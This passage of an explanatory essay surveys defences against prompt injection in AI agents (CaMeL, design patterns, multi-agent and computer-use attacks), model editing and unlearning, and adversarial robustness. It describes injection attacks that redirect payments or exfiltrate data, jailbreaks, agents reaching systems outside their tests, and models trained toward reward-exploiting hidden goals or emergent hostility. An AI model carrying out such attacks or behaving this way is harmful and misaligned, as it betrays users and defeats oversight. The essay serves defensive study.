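LLMbda handles such tasks through a mechanism Garby and colleagues call endorsement. The privileged model can declare, while writing the program and before receiving any outside data, that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular action. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on, although their agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

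Both successes involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same case and said CaMeL was not designed to prevent it. If the insurer tells its assistant to pay whatever account is listed on an invoice, a forged account number appears to come from the same source as a real one. The insurer needs a different check, such as a list of accounts that garages have registered in advance.

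Defenders reply that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their extended version of CaMeL tended to be smaller with more capable models, and modest with the strongest. But they ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they mainly measured how well a model can plan without seeing the data. When Garby and colleagues tested two models with policies on, both completed the same 37.5 percent of tasks. A better model can write a better plan, but it still can't complete a task if the policy forbids an essential step.

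### Six patterns for narrower jobs

A developer can also reduce the loss by building an assistant for one job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend limiting each agent so that, once it has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any harmful action, and they describe six ways to do this.

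| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Text in the retrieved data has no effect on the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | Falsify the result for its own document |
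| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | Falsify the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside data, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, such as a database search |

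Map-reduce would suit the insurer well. A separate model could read each invoice and return only a total and a type of repair, and ordinary code could approve the claim if the total was small and the garage was registered. Hidden instructions in an invoice could make the model report a false total, but this would give a dishonest garage no advantage over printing a false total on the invoice.

How much a pattern reduces a system's usefulness depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning in advance, because a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions it takes. An assistant that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at its first results and decide whether to search again.

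Limiting an agent's tools is sometimes not enough. Even if an agent can only search for files and move them, injected text could make it find private files and move them to a public network drive.

### Agents that remember, delegate and use a screen

By 2026 agents had taken on work that the original CaMeL did not cover, such as handling requests that refer to earlier ones. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planning model reads the saved invoice on Tuesday, instructions hidden in it can affect the new plan. SPA therefore shows the planning model only a description of the saved data, which keeps its original security tag. On a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, but SPA completed only 35.3 percent of the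 tasks with its checks on, compared with 62.5 percent with them off.

When agents delegate work to each other, protecting each one separately can still leave the system insecure. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of information about job applicants. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. Text planted in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent included that text in its request to the messaging agent. Although each agent kept to its own plan, the messaging agent treated the whole request as trustworthy and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

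Giving each agent its own CaMeL leaves a gap, which multi-CaMeL addresses by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Attacks in the paper's benchmark succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Few of these attacks exploited the gap.

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is harder to plan for. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

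An attacker can't add a step to such a plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent followed its plan by clicking on it. A policy on tool calls doesn't help much here because a click, unlike sending an email, has no clear meaning that the policy can refer to. A click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

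Some products use simpler containment. Sophos, a security company, describes agent tools that run commands in a sandbox, although users often have to turn it on. The agent OpenClaw can run its tools in isolated containers, but its documentation warns that this "is not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox like this limits which files and programs a hijacked agent can reach. It does not track where data came from, so it can't stop an agent with permission to send email from using an attacker's address instead of Bob's.

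### Policies, answers and misconfigured controls

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, since he still finds Amazon's cloud permissions system hard to understand after two decades in application security. Girrens and Wang add that CaMeL's protection is only as good as the separate policy for each tool. SPA instead ranks data by secrecy and trustworthiness and applies one general rule about which data may flow where, but the operator still has to assign the ranks.

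When users are often asked to approve doubtful actions, they begin to approve them without reading the requests. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A system like CaMeL should produce fewer requests than one that requires approval for everything, because it needs approval only for actions its policies cannot clear. Willison hopes for well-chosen default policies and a clear interface, so that users rarely have to think about either.

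Permission checks also miss harm that consists only of words. If hidden text in an invoice leads the assistant to tell an employee that an inflated repair bill is normal, it has taken no forbidden action. The employee may then approve the payment, so the human check in the Rule of Two can depend on a summary the attacker has influenced. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a quarantined model's draft email can also contain false statements or secrets hidden in invisible characters. The insurer can reduce the risk by having employees read the original invoice as well as the summary.

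Jailbreaks are a larger gap, because the forbidden answer is itself the harm and the user asks for it. Girrens and Wang exclude them from SPA's protection. A company worried that its model will explain how to make a weapon therefore still needs filters or changes to the model, even if the model has no tools.

Finally, the controls can be wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached outside systems that were not supposed to be part of their tests. Fogel describes attacks that needed only approved commands, and others in which an agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox. He concludes that companies need more containment, including credentials that expire quickly and monitoring that can stop an agent automatically.

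Engineers can patch a misconfigured control in the usual way, and Garby and colleagues' proof rules out a class of errors in the interpreter. The proof does not cover whether the developer has labeled every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

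## Can a flaw be found and removed inside the model?

Limiting what an assistant can do doesn't remove the flaw in its model. To remove it, an engineer would have to find the part that causes the bad behaviour and change only that part, as Walls did in Django. Researchers have come closest to this with single facts, such as which city a landmark is in, but the old answer often comes back when the question is asked differently. No published method removes a model's general weakness to jailbreaks or prompt injection in this way.

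### Three features in two numbers

A developer can look at every weight in its own model. Users of closed-source programs have less access, and Sinha and colleagues point out that these programs are black boxes to them too. But the maker of such a program has source code written for people to read. A model has no equivalent, and training leaves no record of what each weight is for.

Engineers can't find a flaw by studying one number at a time, because each behaviour depends on many numbers and each number affects many behaviours. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers to hold them. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this claim mentions water damage". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect in very small networks.

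Suppose one layer of the insurer's model has only two numbers to work with but must keep track of three kinds of claim. It can give each kind its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{water}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{fire}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad \text{theft}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Later layers measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A water claim scores 1 for water and −0.5 for both fire and theft. If the network treats negative scores as zero, only water registers. A claim for both water and fire damage gives the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.5 for water, 0.5 for fire and −1 for theft. The signals are weaker but still correct, and this works well as long as few features appear at once.

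Now suppose an engineer wants the model to ignore water damage and fixes the first number at zero. Water claims no longer register, but a fire claim is now (0, 0.87) and scores 0.75 instead of 1, and theft also loses a quarter of its strength. The engineer removed exactly the right direction and still weakened two features that had nothing wrong with them. A real layer has thousands of numbers, so any two features can overlap much less, but there are far more features that can overlap.

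### Rewriting one fact

Model editing is the closest thing to a code patch for a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact, then changed the weights there.

To find the place, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the next word should be "Seattle". On the first run the researchers record all the model's internal numbers, its activations. On the second they add random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the city wrong. On the third they keep the noise but restore one recorded activation, at one token and one layer. The effect of that activation is

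$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

If the effect is large, the restored activation carries much of what the model needs to produce the fact.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the recovery came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately, and little from the attention part, which moves information between tokens.

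Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k$, the key, stands for the subject, and the matrix turns it into another list, the value $v = Wk$, which carries what the model associates with that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers compute its key $k_*$ and search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". Then they replace the matrix with

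$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises which keys turn up in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. The first bracket is a column of numbers, the difference between the value they want and the value they have. The second is a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row.

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit takes hold. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the same difference multiplied by

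$$\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This fraction is zero if the two keys don't overlap, but in the layer with two numbers they have to overlap. If the three kinds of claim are equally common, the fraction is −0.5 for both fire and theft, so editing what the model associates with water shifts the other two associations half as far in the opposite direction.

ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL had little effect on similar subjects. After the edits, the model ranked the new answer higher in essentially every test, and in 96.4 percent of tests that reworded the question. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. When the researchers fine-tuned one layer instead, that figure fell to 40.4 percent. In one example, they edited the model to make medicine the field of the physicist Pierre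 Curie. The model's text then credited him with the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, changed little.

Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to correct them. It changes one fact at a time, and in one direction only. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's best-known landmark, because changing that association takes a second edit. The change is easy to spot afterwards. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how its rank-one form can help identify the edited layer. Flaws from ordinary training don't leave such a regular pattern.

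### Whether the edit touches the cause

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact, edited it at several layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, facts with a stronger trace were if anything slightly harder to change. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the range of layers used for editing, but edits inside that range still changed them. The pattern held for other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing helped somewhat in a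 variant of the editing task designed to closely resemble tracing, but even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

A successful edit is not evidence that the editor found the cause. If a Django developer could stop an SQL injection by changing almost any file in the project, colleagues would suspect that the change was masking the flaw. Masking may be enough if it always works, and engineers sometimes block a bug later than the point where it arises. But they then have to test whether the masking is reliable, because nobody can tell from reading the edited weights that the old path is gone.

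Editing one fact in a model often fails to update the facts that follow from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also say that he is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They made several thousand such edits and asked the models about the consequences, counting only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model had right beforehand. The editing methods' average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 percent. In about three quarters of the ROME failures they examined, the model gave a new wrong answer or no answer, rather than the old one.

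The researchers got better results with a much simpler method, which was to leave the weights alone and begin the prompt with a phrase such as "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, this beat ROME by 29 points.

### Editing since 2025

These models are now small and old, and the first editing methods are old too. More recent work has examined what happens after many edits, since a product with a hundred known faults needs a hundred repairs. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer methods on several models. The figures below are for a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, which writes out its working before it answers. SCR leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the new facts from a separate store.

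| Method | New fact given correctly after one edit | After a series of edits | Consequences of the new facts correct after the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| MEND | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 46% | 8% |
| SCR (weights unchanged) | 85% | 90% | 45% |

The early editing methods ROME and MEND ruined the model. With AlphaEdit, published in 2025, the model still worked after the series of edits and kept almost all of its mathematical ability, but it rarely got the consequences of the new facts right. All the methods did worse when the model reasoned. It might start with the new fact and then reason its way back to the old one.

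Ren and colleagues explain the collapse by the uneven way that activations vary. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, they vary about 100 million times more along the strongest direction than along the weakest. If an edit moves the activations by $c_k$ along direction $k$, its relative size there is

$$R_k=\frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$ is the typical size of the signal in that direction over $n$ sample inputs. A shift of 0.01 hardly matters where the typical signal is 10, but it is a hundred times the signal where that is 0.0001. Successive edits can add up in these faint directions until they swamp what was there.

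Ren and colleagues don't assume that the faint directions do anything useful. Larger distortions were associated with less reliable edits for ROME and two other methods, but not for AlphaEdit. The researchers call their theory a hypothesis that others can test, and they don't reject weight editing altogether.

Two methods from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the collapse can be avoided. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that after 500 successive edits, a model with 7 billion weights stayed within about 1 percentage point of its original accuracy on three language tasks. With two competing methods, accuracy had fallen almost to zero after 100 edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. These are the developers' own comparisons, but the methods are an advance on ROME because a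 repair is useful only if the model still works afterwards.

They measure damage to everything else, but a patch also has to remove the fault. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three recent editing methods do so. Standard tests often use a procedure called teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer while it is answering. AlphaEdit scored 96 percent on such a test, but 78 percent when the model had to produce the whole answer by itself. Gu and colleagues then offered the edited models a choice between the old answer, the new answer and "uncertain". The models picked the new answer much less often than the standard scores would suggest. One model wrote "DC Universe", as intended, but went back to its original answer, "New Gods", when given both options.

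Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and conclude that the editors had not really overwritten the model's memory. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since a multiple-choice question is only another kind of prompt, and editing may have disrupted how the model handles such questions. Either way, an engineer trying to close a vulnerability has reason to worry, because the repair held for one form of the question and failed for another, and an attacker can choose the form. The researchers also found that repeated edits to the same fact left traces that made later changes harder to establish or undo, whereas a programmer can cleanly withdraw a bad software patch.

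Retrieval is the practical way to correct facts, but it doesn't help much with vulnerabilities, because attackers try to defeat the text added to the prompt. If that text tells the assistant to ignore instructions in invoices, for example, it has to work even when people write invoices designed to get around it. A sentence saying that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't face this problem.

### Unlearning a subject

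A developer may want to remove a whole subject instead of a single fact, for instance everything a model has learned about making a class of weapon. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. Retraining from scratch without the data achieves this exactly, at great cost. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. A common form trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well, by minimising

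$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, each $L$ is the prediction error on one set of texts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the forgetting counts. Nothing in this formula requires the information to be gone. The error on the unwanted text also goes up if the model merely stops expressing it.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on the difference between removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Some approximate methods come with a proof that the result resembles a model retrained without that data, but researchers developed nearly all of these for classifiers, and most methods for language models only suppress outputs.

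Removal wouldn't guarantee safe outputs either. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator whose training data included no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something very like him, because the data included people's own photographs, some from Disney World. Similarly, a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from school chemistry, and removing all of that chemistry would make the model much less useful. A user can also put the missing information into the prompt and have the model reason from it.

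The best evidence on whether unlearning removes information comes from relearning experiments. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others, which were chosen so that nobody could infer them from the first group. If the information had left the weights, retraining could not have brought those other facts back. Yet the model recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy on facts it had learned in its main training. Bogen and colleagues cite a more troubling result, in which a model regained unlearned knowledge about biological hazards after further training on harmless, unrelated text.

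How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. Suppression is enough for a company that hosts its model and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, provided no prompt gets around it. With an open-weight model, anyone can do the retraining. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technical methods will improve much soon, and advise lawmakers to ask developers for reasonable efforts rather than perfect deletion.

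### Further training can undo safety training

The same fragility affects the training that teaches a model to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened its refusals, though by less. A company could therefore damage the safety training unintentionally by adapting the model to its business.

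In a later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and other colleagues found part of the reason. Safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the reply, where a refusal begins. If the reply got past those tokens without a refusal, the model carried on much as one without safety training would, because the dangerous ability was still there. The researchers used this finding to design training that also affected later tokens.

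Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior elsewhere in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave people. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code was the same, so the model must have generalized from something about the assistant's apparent intention.

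Both results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning lets a developer make a small, local change. Training on a few examples also changes other behavior that relies on the same parts of the model, and nobody can list that behavior beforehand.

### What circuits and audits have found

One of the optimists' best examples also comes from emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. It is meant to reverse superposition. In the two-number layer, it would turn (0.5, 0.87) back into "water and fire".

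The researchers compared the model before and after the bad training and found a feature that had become more active and that normally responded to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced the hostile answers, and weakening it in the misaligned model reduced them. This goes further than causal tracing did with facts, because intervening at the place the researchers identified worked. But they restored the model's behaviour largely through ordinary fine-tuning, which needed only a few hundred good examples, rather than by weakening the feature.

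Anthropic's researchers have traced longer chains of features, known as circuits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas partway through the computation, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also studied a jailbreak that hid a dangerous word in the first letters of other words. The model put the word together without activating the features that normally lead to a refusal. Once it began to answer, features that favour grammatical sentences kept it going, and it refused only after finishing the sentence.

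This explanation identifies the step that failed and why the refusal came late, which is what a security engineer wants from a bug report. But it took skilled people a lot of work to explain a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied a simplified stand-in for the model, which doesn't reproduce everything the original computes.

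An audit starts with less information, since the auditors don't know what is wrong. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Access to the model's internals therefore helped, although some of the successful work relied on searching the training data rather than reading the weights. The teams also knew that there was something to find.

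Some commercial products already read a model's activations to detect harmful content, as Anthropic's latest filters do with a linear probe. But the probe does not remove the model's ability to produce that content. The evidence so far suggests that interpretability has made much more progress in finding faults than in removing them.

### A test for removal

An experiment could distinguish removal from suppression. Researchers would train two copies of a model that differ only in the data that causes some flaw, so that one copy has the flaw and the other never did. A separate team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, would get the first copy, look for the cause and change the weights. The researchers would then retrain both copies on examples of the bad behaviour and count how many each one needs before the behaviour appears. Call these numbers $n_{\text{repaired}}$ and $n_{\text{clean}}$.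 If the flaw is gone, the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{repaired}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}$$

should be close to 1. If the repair only hid the flaw, the repaired copy will pick it up again much faster and the ratio will be far below 1. The repaired copy would also have to match the clean one on ordinary tasks, and resist attempts to bring out the behaviour by prompting.

A ratio near 1 across several kinds of flaw, in models as large as commercial ones, would show that developers can patch a model in the sense that Django's developers patch code. If good teams kept getting low ratios, it would be justified to treat every repair inside a model as a mitigation, though this wouldn't prove that removal is impossible.

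Prompt injection would be hard to test this way, because researchers can't easily build the clean copy. They can leave a bad batch of code or a concealed goal out of training and still have a useful model. But an assistant has to act on some of what it reads, such as the account number on an invoice, and a copy that had never learned to do so would be no use for comparison.

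## Does a repair hold against attacks it was not built for?

A repair that only hides a flaw is good enough if no attack can expose the flaw again. Django's four-line check meets that standard because it rejects everything except the joining words on its list. Developers instead base most repairs to AI models on known attacks and hope the repairs also stop attacks that look different. Researchers have tested this for more than a decade, first on image classifiers and then on language models, and new attacks have usually got through. The few defences that have held up either cover a narrow, well-defined set of attacks or don't need to recognise an attack.

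### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see, including changes that made one network label a series of photographs as ostriches.

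Random noise did much less harm than changes chosen by the search. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly. The chosen changes were about a sixteenth as large and reduced its accuracy to zero.

Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images. The weakness therefore couldn't have come from one bad batch of data or one unlucky training run, and a developer couldn't expect to remove it by training the same kind of model again.

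### Disputed causes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is simple addition. Suppose the insurer's damage classifier multiplies every number in a photograph by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive score means "damaged". An attacker changes each number by at most $\epsilon$, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by

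$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is how many numbers the photograph contains. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has $224\times224\times3 = 150{,}528$ numbers. If $\epsilon$ is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and $m$ is 0.01, the score falls by

$$\tfrac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9.$$

A car that scored 3, a 95 percent chance of being damaged, now scores −2.9, a chance of about 5 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015.

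Real networks are not this simple, but engineers build them largely from linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this made networks linear enough for the sum to apply, and a fast attack based on it fooled several networks. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured this and found that networks were far from linear even for small changes to an image, and less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sum shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it can't fully explain why the attacks work on deep networks.

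Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. For example, if garages photograph most of the damaged cars and their cameras leave a faint pattern in the pictures, the pattern helps to predict damage, so a classifier will learn it along with the dents. But an attacker can add or remove the pattern without anyone noticing.

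To make this precise, let $y$ be 1 for a damaged car and −1 for an undamaged one, and let $f(x)$ measure how strongly a feature is present in photograph $x$, relative to the average. The feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0,$$

which means that on average it points to the right answer. It is robust if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\,\big] > 0.$$

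A dent passes both tests. The camera pattern passes only the first, and ordinary training rewards the classifier for using it anyway.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then gave it that class's label. For example, a dog that the network mistook for a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3 percent of normal photographs when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7 percent when every class always got the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10 percent, and normal training gave 95.3 percent. The second result is more striking because anything the network learned from the visible dogs would have lowered its accuracy, so the nearly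 invisible changes must have carried real information about cats.

This would also explain why the same image fools several networks, since they all learn the same fragile patterns. It would make repair harder, too. If a classifier errs because it uses information that helps it, there is no defect to correct, and making it safer means giving up some of that information.

The account doesn't cover every case, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without using fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are as useful as they seem. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues offer a third explanation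 in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). They proved that, on a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions, any model's error rate limits the average distance from an input to the nearest error. Even a small error rate therefore leaves mistakes close to most inputs. Nobody knows how far this applies to photographs.

### Training against the worst case

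Without an agreed cause to remove, developers have mostly trained models on the attacks themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues added altered digits to the training set, and the network's error rate on such digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. But they made the test images with the same fast method as the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a more general goal:

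$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$L$ measures how wrong a model with weights $\theta$ is about an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image from a set of permitted changes $\mathcal{S}$, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The maximum is the value of $L$ under the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst case over images from the data source $\mathcal{D}$, and training looks for the weights that minimize this average.

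The training program attacks the current model, adjusts its weights using the attacked images, and then attacks the updated model. The model therefore trains on attacks made for its current version rather than on a fixed collection of old ones. Under the strongest attacks in the paper, Mądry and colleagues' networks correctly classified 89 percent of handwritten digits and 46 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The networks had to be much larger than ordinary classification requires. Mądry and colleagues concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

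The protection extends only to changes in $\mathcal{S}$. A classifier trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail if someone rotates the photograph or puts a sticker on the car. The program is also not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and never found a much worse change, which is good evidence but not proof that none exists.

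### A guarantee with a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does give a proof. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the change has little effect on which answer is most common.

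Suppose the classifier gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, and that $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Then no change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the system's answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With those probabilities and $\sigma=0.5$, $R$ is about 0.64.

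The proof works for any classifier, however large. But the system has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability, not certainty. Cohen and colleagues also show that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than $R$, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows the best result they found for each length.

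| Length of change covered | Images with a guaranteed correct answer | Images classified correctly with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These lengths are small. The attack on the damage classifier, which changed 150,528 numbers by 1/255 each, has a length of about 1.5. Nobody could see that change, yet a guarantee up to 1.0 doesn't cover it, and a guarantee up to 2.0 is available for only 19 percent of images. Guarantees still usually cover only changes too small for people to see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), and they take a lot of computing.

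Neither method transfers easily to invoices and prompts. The size of a change to a photograph can be measured, and a small change leaves the car looking the same. In text, changing "reject" to "approve" can matter more than rewriting the whole page. So far nobody has found a set $\mathcal{S}$ that contains every way of hiding an instruction in an invoice and can also be searched for the worst one.

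### The record of broken defences

Many other defences for image classifiers had no proof, and their designers tested them on known attacks. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. It is also the standard test in computer security, where engineers assume the attacker knows how the system works. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used adaptive attacks to evade ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples.

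A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Attack programs usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Seven defences worked by making the gradient useless. The standard attacks failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed, and the researchers developed ways to find them.

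Designers learned from this and began trying adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate such tests and that each defence needs an attack tailored to it. A developer therefore can't certify a repair by running a standard set of attacks, as Django's team can by running its regression tests.

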